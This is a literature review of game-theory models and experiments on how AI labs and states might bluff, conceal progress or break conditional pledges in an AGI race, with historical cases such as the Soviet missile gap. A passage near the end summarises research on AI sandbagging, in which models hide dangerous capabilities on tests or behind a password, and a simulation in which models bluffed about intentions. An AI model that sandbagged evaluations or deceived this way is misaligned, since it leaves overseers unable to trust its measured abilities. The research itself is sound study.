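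*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. Two states choose their safety levels as before, but the one with the higher score is no longer certain to win. Its chance of winning depends on the size of its advantage and on how decisive the race is, which the paper calls m. A state ahead by 0.5 wins 73% of the time if m is 2 and 99% if m is 10. When m is low, cutting precautions raises a state's chance of winning only slightly, so states take more care.

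If states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop their precautions. In the paper's main example, which has strong enmity, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and riskier when it is higher. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and to rise as the route becomes clear. If AGI follows that pattern, revealing that labs are close would be most dangerous shortly before one succeeds, which is also when a stop-and-assist clause is supposed to apply.

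They use the model to interpret the Soviet Union's exaggeration of its missile programme in the late 1950s. Soviet leaders hoped the United States would see a hopeless gap and give up. The Americans couldn't see the gap, believed they were behind, and sped up. The model doesn't include states making claims, so the case illustrates how a state behaves when it thinks it is weak but doesn't test a theory of bluffing.

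### Claims that make a rival speed up

A true statement can have the same effect. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. The lab also knows whether it has reached a technical milestone, but its rival doesn't. If the lab publishes a warning, outsiders can patch the vulnerability, but the rival also learns something about the lab's progress, because advanced labs find such dangers more often. The rival then decides whether to bring forward its next investment.

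In Ding's numerical example, 70% of labs with such evidence are advanced, and the rival wants to speed up if it thinks the probability that a lab is advanced is above 60%. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. If it sped up after every warning, advanced labs, which have more to lose from being chased, would keep quiet so often that too few warnings would come from them for the rival to want to speed up. Instead, 18% of advanced labs and 28% of the others publish, so the probability that a lab that publishes a warning is advanced falls to exactly 60%.

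Rewarding labs for publishing can make this worse. When Ding raises the private benefit of a warning from 4 to 7, the shares that publish rise to 33% and 50%, but the rival now speeds up every time, so warnings increase the overall risk of an accident instead of slightly reducing it. In the original example, adding a confidential channel that lets labs warn defenders without telling the rival cuts the rival's response to a public warning from 61% to about 8%.

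These results depend on the rival still being able to catch up. Ding notes that if the lead were too large to close, news of progress would discourage the rival instead, and advanced labs would have a reason to publicise their progress. Labs in the model can't fake a warning, but the same reasoning extends to bluffs. A lab that wants to frighten a rival into stopping has to claim a lead too large to close, because a smaller claim would suggest that the rival can still win and that the prize is near.

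Research on patent races describes similar choices. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) examines when a firm should delay or conceal an intermediate result that would help its opponent. It also lists reasons other economists have given for revealing results, including showing strength and commitment and driving out competitors who dislike risk.

Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani's 2011 article *Preemption Games with Private Information* studies firms that keep improving an innovation in secret. Each firm knows its own progress, can only guess at its rivals', and chooses when to patent. Waiting gives it time for further improvements but risks letting someone else file first. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that these races last longer on average than races in which progress is public. The result depends on the first firm to file taking the prize, and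 the firms don't choose how fast or how safely to work. For AGI, the result suggests only that secrecy could delay an announcement, not that it would slow the hidden work. A rival waiting for an announcement before stepping aside would keep racing in the meantime.

### What a rival is thought to be doing

A competitor may also speed up because of what it thinks a rival is doing now, regardless of what the rival has already achieved. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first is x, which is less than one half.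 If either accelerates, the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by c. Both countries know all these values, but neither sees the other's choice before making its own.

Acceleration is worthwhile against a slower opponent if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so the left side is 16. If c is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. If c is 30, the payoffs to one country are as follows.

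| | The other keeps to the normal pace | The other accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 60 | 14 |
| Accelerates | 46 | 30 |

In the RAND model, each country now wants to match the other, so even when c is high, restraint is rational only for a country that expects the other to show restraint too. Martin and Kelly (2026) make a stronger claim in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, arguing that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

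Abraham and colleagues leave private information to later work. A simple way to add it is to let each country be unsure what the other is doing. If it thinks the other is accelerating with probability r, it prefers the normal pace as long as

60(1 − r) + 14r > 46(1 − r) + 30r,

which holds when r is below about 47%. Two countries that would both rather go slowly can therefore end up racing because each is slightly more suspicious than that. A boast about imminent AGI is dangerous here if listeners take it as evidence of a secret acceleration, even if the boaster's real aim was to make them give up.

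In another version of the RAND report's model, the countries choose again each round until one of them reaches AGI. Each can then adopt a "grim trigger", keeping to the normal pace until the other accelerates and then accelerating for good. This is a conditional commitment, like a promise to pause if rivals pause, but it depends on the rival's conduct and not on how close the rival is to AGI. In the prisoner's dilemma case, the threat works only if enough rounds are likely to remain for the punishment to hurt. Overstatement therefore has a second harmful effect, because a lab that persuades everyone that AGI is probably one round away weakens the threat that was restraining them all.

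Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Convincing such a firm that AGI is dangerous may not be enough to stop it from racing.

### Pausing when the rival's latest models are secret

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out how quickly firms must detect defection for grim triggers to work. In its model, two firms continuously choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. If the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

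The firms would like to "pace", meaning to advance exactly as fast as safety does. In the version with hidden progress, a firm keeps each new model internal for time L, and its rival sees the model only when it is deployed. Each firm paces as long as everything it has seen is consistent with its rival pacing too. Once it sees anything else, it races forever. A firm that cheats can race unobserved for time L. By the time its rival responds, the cheating firm has a lead of L(1 − g), which it keeps.

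The table shows how much delay this arrangement can withstand if safety advances at half the racing speed. The figures come from Fudenberg and Koh's formula, using invented values of α = 0.4, β = 0.2 and a discount rate of 0.3, all per year. The risk of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety.

| Yearly rate of disaster when ahead of safety | Longest delay at which both firms still pace |
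|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | None: they race even if they can see everything |
| 0.11 | About 6 months |
| 0.15 | About 3 years |
| 0.20 or more | Any delay, because racing isn't worth the risk |

Between the two extremes, whether firms can trust each other to pace depends on how long they keep progress hidden. At a rate of 0.11, they can if they deploy new models within four months, but not if they hold them back for a year. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, which would shorten or remove the delay before rivals learn of it. One way to do this is through an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access.

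In the model, no lab can falsify what its rival eventually sees. If a lab could hide an AI model beyond the usual delay, L would in effect be longer, and a rival that expected this might refuse to pace at all. Honest labs would then suffer from undeserved suspicion. Overstating progress would backfire at once, because a lab that claimed to be further ahead than the agreed pace allowed would appear to be cheating, and a rival that believed the claim would start racing.

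An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop before a certain point. The paper also considers news that arrives after a random delay. When the news is very slow, racing for ever can become self-enforcing, because a firm that stops can't expect the other to find out and follow in time. If both do race for ever, disaster is certain. When the news is fast but not instant, both firms stop, but each would prefer to do so only after confirming that the other has.

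The paper then lets each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If trust is very low, the firms always race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. In this middle range, a modest improvement in detection can make matters worse. It lowers the expected loss from waiting for proof, so firms that would have stopped immediately wait for the other to stop first. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

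### When the listener can attack

The same kind of private information can lead to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why states fight when both could avoid the costs of war by agreeing to its likely result beforehand. One of his answers is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and incentives to misrepresent it.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. If state A has a 0.6 chance of winning, any agreement that gives it between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. But suppose B is stronger than A thinks, and A's real chance is only 0.4. A demands 60, leaving 40 for B. B expects 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, so it fights. B could have told A how strong it was, but a weak B would have said the same to get a better deal, so A had no reason to believe it. Fearon also recognised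 the opposite incentive: a state may hide its strength because revealing it would help the enemy prepare or would spoil a surprise attack.

In his model, states bargain over a settlement, and their strength is fixed. A project close to AGI resembles a state that is about to become much stronger, so its rivals have a reason to act while they still can. Emery-Xu and colleagues review work that supports this. Bas and Coe modelled a strong state that gets imperfect intelligence about a weaker one's weapons programme. They found that the programme's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than its mere existence does. Meirowitz and Sartori found that states prefer to keep their capabilities private to get better bargains, even though this makes war more likely.

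If rivals decide whether to attack a project based on how soon they expect it to finish, the project can make itself safer by seeming slow enough that they think they can wait. It can do this without denying that it is working on AGI.

Sometimes, though, the weaker side gains from uncertainty. Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström's 2008 article *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* considers a small power that may have developed weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections, and a big power that can't be sure whether it has them. Baliga and Sjöström show that ambiguity can substitute for weapons, so a small power that can stay ambiguous has less reason to build any. But the big power then has to act without knowing the small power's capabilities. They identify conditions under which the benefit outweighs this disadvantage.

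A simplified example shows why ambiguity can deter. Suppose a big power gains 4 by attacking an unarmed state and loses 6 by attacking an armed one. It attacks only if it thinks the chance that the state is armed is below 40%. If half of the states that refuse inspections are armed and it can't tell which, it attacks none of them, so the unarmed half are safe too. If they had to let inspectors in, the unarmed states would need to arm themselves or risk an attack.

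Ambiguity works in this example because finished weapons deter an attack. A state that threatens to sabotage projects close to AGI has the opposite preferences, at least until a project succeeds: it wants to stop the advanced projects and leave the others alone. Suppose it gains 4 by sabotaging a close project and loses 6 by sabotaging a distant one, because it starts a needless conflict. It then sabotages a project only if it thinks the probability that the project is close is above 60%. Ambiguity can therefore protect a developer that is close to AGI, while a developer that is far from it would want inspectors to confirm that.

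These incentives could change again at the end of the race. A project that had AGI and could use it for defence might want to prove this, since an attack would now be futile. A project far from AGI might pretend to have the same capability. In an extended model, projects would therefore benefit from concealing their progress for most of the race and boasting at the end, and an attacker would have to guess which stage a project had reached.

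Mutual assured AI malfunction, proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also involves a race in which progress is partly hidden, although Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present it as a strategy and not as a formal model. States learn about each other's progress through espionage and whatever their rivals choose to reveal. The threat of sabotage deters a state from racing towards a dangerous system only if the state expects its rivals to notice. A state that thinks it can hide its project therefore has less reason to give it up and more reason to keep it well hidden.

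Jason Ross Arnold's 2025 article *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals can watch for chip purchases and data centre construction but may miss an advance in algorithms that gets more out of the same hardware. They may also mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, raises a different problem with applying nuclear deterrence to AGI. If the winner's advantage is large enough, each side has an incentive to deploy an unfinished and unsafe system to stop the other from deploying first. On that view, news that a rival is close would lead a side to deploy its own system recklessly instead of attacking the rival.

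Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics of the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, also from 2025. The original paper had already suggested reducing mistaken attacks by using AI systems to verify what a project was doing without revealing its secrets. This would help a project far from AGI show that it was harmless. A project close to AGI would have good reason to refuse, and its refusal would reveal its progress only if projects far from AGI nearly always agreed to verification.

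### Which models contain a pledge

*The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, comes closest to modelling a stop-and-assist clause. In its model, a leader and a laggard can each harm the other by deploying risky technology. The laggard gives up work on one type of technology, and the leader shares some of its other discoveries in return. The arrangement is self-enforcing because sharing keeps the laggard capable of racing again if the leader breaks its word. If the leader only paid the laggard to stay out, it might stop paying once the laggard was too far behind to return.

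When the rewards for winning are high, this bargain works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is very close would rather race, and a leader that is very far ahead has little reason to share. In this bargain the leader helps the laggard, whereas under OpenAI's clause the project that steps aside helps the one that is ahead. The clause offers the helper nothing comparable in return, so it depends more on the helper's goodwill.

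The paper concludes that such bargains don't require perfect monitoring. But if the two sides could misstate their progress, both would have reasons to. In an extension of the model, a laggard far behind would overstate its progress to seem worth bargaining with. One that was very close might understate its progress to get the leader's discoveries while it secretly caught up.

Several of the models include conditional promises or threats, but none combines hidden progress and the freedom to lie about it with a pledge to stop if a rival is close to AGI.

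| Model | Does it contain a promise or threat that depends on a rival? | What an AGI pledge would add |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues | No | A chance to make false claims, and an option to stop |
| Ding | No; the rival simply follows its interests | A promise by the rival to stop, and false claims |
| Hopenhayn and Squintani | No | A choice of speed and safety, and a promise to stop |
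| Abraham and colleagues | Yes, in the repeated version: accelerate if the rival does | Doubt about what the rival is doing and how close it is |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on pacing | Yes: race if the rival is seen to race | False reports, and a trigger based on closeness to AGI |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on stopping | Yes: a firm may stop once it knows the rival has | False reports of having stopped |
| Fearon; Baliga and Sjöström | A possible attack, but no promise | A project whose strength changes as it nears AGI |
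| Mutual assured AI malfunction | Yes: sabotage a rival that seems dangerous | Explicit payoffs and beliefs |
| *The IAEA Solution* | Yes: stay out if the leader shares | Uncertainty about the size of the gap |

### Revealing progress only to a rival that has made the right promise

Several of these problems arise because a lab has to reveal its progress before it knows how the rival will use the information. The rival might stop, as it promised, or it might copy the research and speed up. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton propose a way to avoid this in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, first released in 2022. Their players are computer agents that have private information and can inspect each other's commitments. Each agent's commitment specifies what it will do and what it will reveal, depending on the other's commitment.

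Suppose a lab can prove that it is close to AGI, but the proof would expose a valuable research method. The lab might commit to revealing the proof only if its rival has committed to stop on receiving it and not to use the method. A rival that has submitted exactly this commitment gets the proof and stops, while one that has submitted a commitment to copy the method gets nothing. The lab never has to risk showing its evidence before the rival has committed. This example applies the paper's framework to AGI, which the paper itself doesn't do.

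DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem, a result about which outcomes rational players can sustain. It gives conditions under which the agents reach outcomes that are efficient given the true facts, without a mediator. They also describe programs that can approximately carry out such commitments. This isn't trivial, because two programs that each need the other's output before producing their own could run forever.

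The result holds only if each side can read the other's commitment and nobody can later change it. A program can meet both requirements, but a company's board can reinterpret a promise or abandon it after seeing the evidence. The information must also be verifiable once revealed. This protects rivals against overstatement, because a lab that is far from AGI can't use the device to prove that it is close. The device does less to prevent concealment, because a lab that fears sabotage or wants to finish undisturbed can submit a commitment that reveals nothing to anyone. If honest labs sometimes lack evidence to show, rivals can't infer from its silence that it is hiding progress.

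## Experiments on lying, silence and conditional promises

Most of these models assume that a lab will lie, stay silent or break a promise whenever it gains by doing so, and that its rivals will expect this. Economists have tested both assumptions by paying people, usually students, to play simple games in which one player has information that another needs.

### How often people lie for money

In *Deception* (2005), the economist Uri Gneezy paired students who never met. One student, the sender, knew how each of two options would divide some money between the pair. The other, the receiver, chose an option knowing only the sender's message about which one would earn the receiver more. The true message always cost the sender money. Gneezy ran three versions with 75 pairs in each. He also had other students choose directly between the same two divisions, so they could take the extra money without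 lying.

| Sender's gain if the receiver believes a lie | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied | Students who took the money when no lie was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

When students could gain $10 and cost someone else $10, nine in ten took the money openly, but only about half lied to get it. Many people evidently dislike lying itself, which suggests less bluffing than theory implies. The students also lied less when the lie did more harm. But when the harm stayed at $10 and the gain rose from $1 to $10, the share who lied tripled. A lab that lied to a rival and frightened it into giving up would gain billions of dollars, and its leaders might tell themselves that the lie had spared the world a dangerous race.

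In a simpler experiment, people roll a die in private, so nobody can catch them lying, and receive more money for reporting a higher number. Across 72 studies with more than 32,000 participants in 43 countries, people still gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. However, their lies cost only the experimenter money, and they had no competitors.

Some senders mislead by telling the truth, because they expect the receiver not to believe it. Counting them as deceivers raises the measured frequency of deception in games like Gneezy's by about 20 to 30 percentage points. A lab with a reputation for hype could conceal a breakthrough in the same way, by announcing it and letting rivals dismiss the news.

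People can also lie out of rivalry. Cabrales, an economist, ran games in which the two players' interests sometimes conflicted and sometimes matched, and found more miscommunication than earlier experiments had. Some senders seemed to dislike lying but lied anyway to keep the receiver from earning more than them. Competing labs may care about relative position at least as much as students do, which is a reason not to rely on Gneezy's lower figures.

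### Exaggeration that listeners fail to discount

About 78% of Gneezy's receivers followed the message, but unlike a rival lab, they had no way of knowing that the sender's interests opposed theirs. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, studied listeners who knew the sender's motive.

The paper's main sessions, at the University of California, Los Angeles, involved 92 people, mostly undergraduates. Average earnings across all its sessions ranged from about $10 to $32, plus a $5 attendance fee. In each round, the sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent the receiver a message naming one of those numbers. The receiver then picked a number from 1 to 9 and earned most by matching the secret one. The sender earned most if the receiver's choice exceeded the secret number by a fixed gap, which both players knew.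 For a lab, the gap would be the amount by which it wants a rival to overestimate its progress.

Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts how closely the numbers, messages and choices are related for each gap. The table compares the predicted and observed correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Gap | Secret number and message: theory / actual | Message and receiver's choice: theory / actual | Secret number and receiver's choice: theory / actual |
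|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.54 | 0 / 0.21 |

As the theory predicts, messages became less informative as the gap grew. But with a gap of 1.2 or more, the messages carried more information than the theory allows, and with gaps of 2 and 4, receivers also trusted them more than they should have. Cai and Wang call this overcommunication.

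Senders still exaggerated often. With a gap of 4, the secret number was below 9 in 468 rounds, which left the sender room to exaggerate. By Cai and Wang's counts, the message was too high in 78% of those rounds, correct in 16% and too low in 6%. The messages were still informative because senders exaggerated by different amounts. When the secret number was 7, they usually sent 9. When it was 1, they sent 5 more often than any other number, which is the best message if the receiver believes every message.

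Receivers discounted these messages, but too little. After a message of 9, the secret number averaged 6.0 and receivers chose 6.6 on average. After a message of 5, the number averaged 3.3 and they chose 4.3. Receivers earned about 66 points a round, but could have earned about 72 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Senders earned 37 points, compared with the 29 that theory predicts. Overstating therefore worked better than predicted, even though every receiver knew exactly how much the sender wanted to mislead them.

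Receivers did not improve with practice. In one session, 32 people played 31 rounds with a gap of 4, and receivers averaged 67.8 points in the first five rounds and 61.6 in the last six. To test whether receivers trusted senders because they saw them as experts, Cai and Wang ran a session with 48 people in which they made senders less expert by giving them a signal that had a 10% chance of being a random number. Receivers still relied on the messages about as much.

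Cai and Wang favour the explanation that people differ in how many steps ahead they think. Some senders always tell the truth, and some receivers always believe what they are told. A more sophisticated sender names the number they want the receiver to choose, and a more sophisticated receiver subtracts the gap. About three-quarters of the participants fitted one of these types or a still more sophisticated one. When the sender and receiver are mismatched, the receiver can choose a number that is too high or too low. For example, a receiver who subtracts 4 from an honest claim of 7 will choose 3, which is too low.

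*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports that 25 years of experiments support the prediction that people share less information as their interests diverge. The experiments give little or no support to the prediction that people respond by giving vague ranges. Senders instead tend to report a number higher than the true one. If labs do the same, rivals could learn something from a precise claim about AGI, provided they knew roughly how much to subtract.

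In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two senders compete to influence one receiver, who didn't know what either of them wanted. The senders exaggerated consistently at first, then more and more, until communication broke down. This is closer to the position of a lab listening to several competitors with mixed motives than an experiment where the receiver knows what the senders want. It suggests that overstatement may work for a while and then stop working, because listeners eventually learn very little from the claims they hear.

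A company can also spend months checking a claim, hire analysts and argue about the answer internally, which these students could not do. But the students had a table showing everyone's payoffs, and they found out after each round whether they had been fooled. A lab deciding whether to abandon its AGI programme would have no such table and would probably make the decision only once.

### Silence that listeners don't question

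In theory, a lab with checkable evidence of its progress can't hide that progress for long, because rivals will treat silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people reason this way. One player, the sender, saw a number from 1 to 5 and could show it to the receiver or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. The sender earned more if the guess was higher, and the receiver earned more if it was accurate.

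If unravelling were complete, receivers would guess 1 whenever they saw nothing. Senders showed high numbers but withheld low ones more often than the theory allows. Many receivers guessed too high when a sender was silent, unless they got repeated feedback on what silent senders had hidden. Jin and her co-authors also asked senders what they expected receivers to guess. The senders' answers were accurate on average and closely matched how much they withheld, so they were hiding low numbers because they correctly expected receivers to guess too high.

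The earlier example with five levels of evidence, from 0.1 to 0.5, shows how this could affect a pledge. In that example, a fully sceptical rival assigns 0.1 to a silent lab. Suppose a less sceptical rival assigns it 0.25. Labs with evidence for 0.1 and 0.2 will then both stay silent. Their true average is 0.15, so the rival overestimates their progress by 0.1 on average, even though no lab has lied.

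The same mistake can help a lab conceal its progress. Suppose labs far from AGI want to prove that they are far away, and three-quarters of them can. If a rival starts with a 0.3 probability that a lab is close to AGI, silence should raise it to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25), or about 0.63. A rival that acts at 0.5 should then act, but if it moves its estimate only halfway, to about 0.47, it won't. Jin and her colleagues didn't test this reversed version, but the result would differ only if their receivers were much more sceptical of one kind of silence than of the other.

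Feedback is harder to get outside experiments. A receiver in the experiment could learn within minutes what a silent sender had been hiding, and then meet another silent sender in the next round. An AI lab may not find out what its rival was withholding until years later, if ever.

### Promises to contribute if enough others do

People can also misjudge each other's promises. A lab that would slow down if its rivals did may refuse to go first. People face the same difficulty in experiments on public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they paid. In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) designed a rule to remove the risk of going first. Each person names a number and contributes only if at least that many people contribute in total.

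Suppose five labs are deciding whether to slow down. Slowing down costs a lab 10, and each lab that does so makes all five safer by an amount worth 4 to each. A lab that slows down alone loses 6, but if three slow down, each of them gains 12 − 10 = 2. A lab therefore can't lose by promising to slow down if a minimum number of labs do so, as long as that minimum is three or more, counting itself. Reischmann and Oechssler call such a promise an unexploitable message.

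If all five labs name three, each gains 10, but a lab that drops out gains 16, because the other four still slow down. If all five name five, a lab that drops out ends the arrangement and gets nothing, so no lab has a reason to drop out. Reischmann and Oechssler proved that if people send only unexploitable messages and revise them step by step when a change would benefit them, the process can settle only on efficient outcomes, in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

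Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, compared a rule of this kind with ordinary voluntary contributions in the laboratory. In repeated play, people contributed significantly more when they could attach conditions. This held both when everyone valued the public good equally and knew it, and when people valued it differently and knew only their own valuation. The second result matters for labs because a lab can't be sure how much its competitors value safety. Labs may hesitate to slow down partly because each fears being the only one to do so, and a conditional promise can reduce that fear without anyone having to bluff.

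In the experiments, however, a computer collects the contributions, so nobody can pretend to have paid. If one of the five labs claimed to have slowed down but secretly carried on, it would gain 16 instead of 10, and each honest lab's gain would fall from 10 to 6. If three labs did this, the two honest ones would lose 2 each. A promise that carried no risk in the experiment would then put any lab that kept it at risk of a loss, and the cheating labs would have a strong reason to conceal their progress.

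### A disaster that begins at an unknown point

These labs knew what they were promising, but a trigger such as "close to AGI" leaves open when anyone has to act. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a related problem in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute towards a threshold, and the whole group would suffer a loss if it fell short. The threshold was 150 units in some groups, while players in others knew only that it was between 100 and 200.

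Most groups that knew the threshold raised enough to reach it, but contributions collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss had little effect, so people stopped cooperating specifically because they were unsure where the danger began.

To see why, suppose the disaster would cost each of ten players 20, and each unit contributed costs the giver 1. If the players know the threshold is 100, each can give 10. Anyone who gives less saves at most 10 and loses 20, so nobody cuts back. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150. Each extra unit in that range lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 2 to the group but only 0.2 to the giver. No player therefore gains by giving more, even though they would all like the group to do so.

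If the range narrows to between 95 and 105, each unit lowers the risk by ten percentage points and is worth 2 to the person paying for it. Contributing then makes sense as long as the others do their share. In this example, the incentive changes when the range is 20 units wide. Barrett and Dannenberg tested for such a dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, and their results strongly supported the prediction that groups would succeed when uncertainty was just small enough and fail when it was slightly larger.

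Players' promises also became less reliable. When groups knew the threshold, what players proposed, pledged and gave were closely related. When they didn't, players pledged less than they had proposed for the group and then gave less than they had pledged. An AI lab can mislead others without misstating its progress, by making a sincere-sounding promise to slow down near AGI and then doing less than it promised once it is unclear whether that point has been reached.

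"Close to AGI" is vaguer than the range in these games, where players knew the odds of each possible threshold. In another experiment, groups did especially badly when they didn't know those odds. Groups did better if members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold. Its own experiment gave some groups a warning that narrowed the uncertainty. A warning that put the threshold within 10% of its true value improved cooperation, though not reliably, and one accurate to within 30% did not help. An evaluation that shows only that a lab is probably a few years from AGI may therefore do little to make its competitors hold back.

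The games resemble a joint slowdown more than a stop-and-assist clause. In the games, everybody's contributions count towards one total and the players don't set the danger threshold, whereas a stop-and-assist clause depends on a single rival's progress. The companies that write the clause can also choose a more precise trigger, which climate negotiators can't do with the climate. Nobody in these experiments could bluff about how near the threshold was.

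### Simulated AI races

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise about the AI race. Players represent rival governments and AI companies, and decide in each round what to research and which policies to adopt. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. The patterns they noticed included races that destabilised the world, international agreements that players struggled to keep robust, and the importance of cybersecurity for AI developers.

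Players who worry about theft have a reason to hide what they have built. But the article describes facilitators' impressions and doesn't compare groups playing under different rules, so it can't show whether secrecy weakened the agreements. The facilitators also chose how AI would develop in the game, which will have affected how tempting it was to race.

In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in a crisis. The models sometimes signalled one course of action while planning another. These bluffs were about intentions, not capability, so they are closer to a lab announcing a pause while it keeps working than to a lab exaggerating how close it is to AGI. The results are also weak evidence of how executives would behave, because a model in a fictional crisis has no company or reputation to lose.

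An earlier paper, *AI Sandbagging* (2024), is more directly relevant to concealment. Teun van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while performing normally on harmless ones. They also trained models to hide particular abilities unless given a password. These models are old now, and the researchers tested whether such deception is possible, not whether any company practises it. But a lab that wanted to seem further from AGI could use the same methods, and an outside evaluator who saw only the test scores might not notice.

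## How states and firms have bluffed about their progress

The players in these experiments competed for modest sums, and the researchers could always see who was bluffing. Governments and companies have misled rivals about their progress when much more was at stake. In some cases, satellites, defectors or captured records later revealed the truth. None of the four cases below concerns AI. Only the Soviet biological weapons programme broke a mutual promise, and in no case had a rival pledged to step aside for whoever was ahead, so the cases mainly show how rivals react to a bluff when they have made no such pledge.

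### Soviet missiles and the "missile gap"

In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, a weapon that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both achievements were real, but Soviet leaders claimed much more. In February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, said that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he also boasted that it was turning out missiles "like sausages", although he knew this was untrue.

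The missile was in fact too cumbersome to deploy widely. Its fuel couldn't stay in the tanks for long, and it needed so much supporting equipment that the Soviet Union put it into service at only one location, as Bird and Bird explain in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of essays and declassified CIA documents. The table compares the number of Soviet launchers with American intelligence agencies' forecasts from February 1960.

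| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

For mid-1961, the joint forecast was 35 to 50 times too high.

Khrushchev's boasts explain only part of this error. In November 1957, more than a year before he claimed mass production, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, writes that no solid evidence supported this number. Analysts had previously predicted about 500 long-range Soviet bombers, and when those bombers did not appear, Air Force intelligence switched to missiles and kept the figure. The boasts then reinforced what many Americans already believed. In June 1959, a CIA paper accepted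 the claim of mass production as fact.

Some Americans had an interest in believing the Soviet Union's exaggerated claims about its missiles. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, and the Air Force would get the money. In August 1960 the Air Force forecast about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, forecast about 50. An executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. People inside a rival lab who want a bigger budget or looser safety rules could have a similar interest in believing an exaggerated claim about AGI.

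*Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965) describes the Soviet missile claims as an attempt to deceive the West for political gain. Among other things, Khrushchev wanted a German peace treaty on his own terms, and he had set a six-month deadline for it. NATO's members refused together, and his campaign faded in the first half of 1959.

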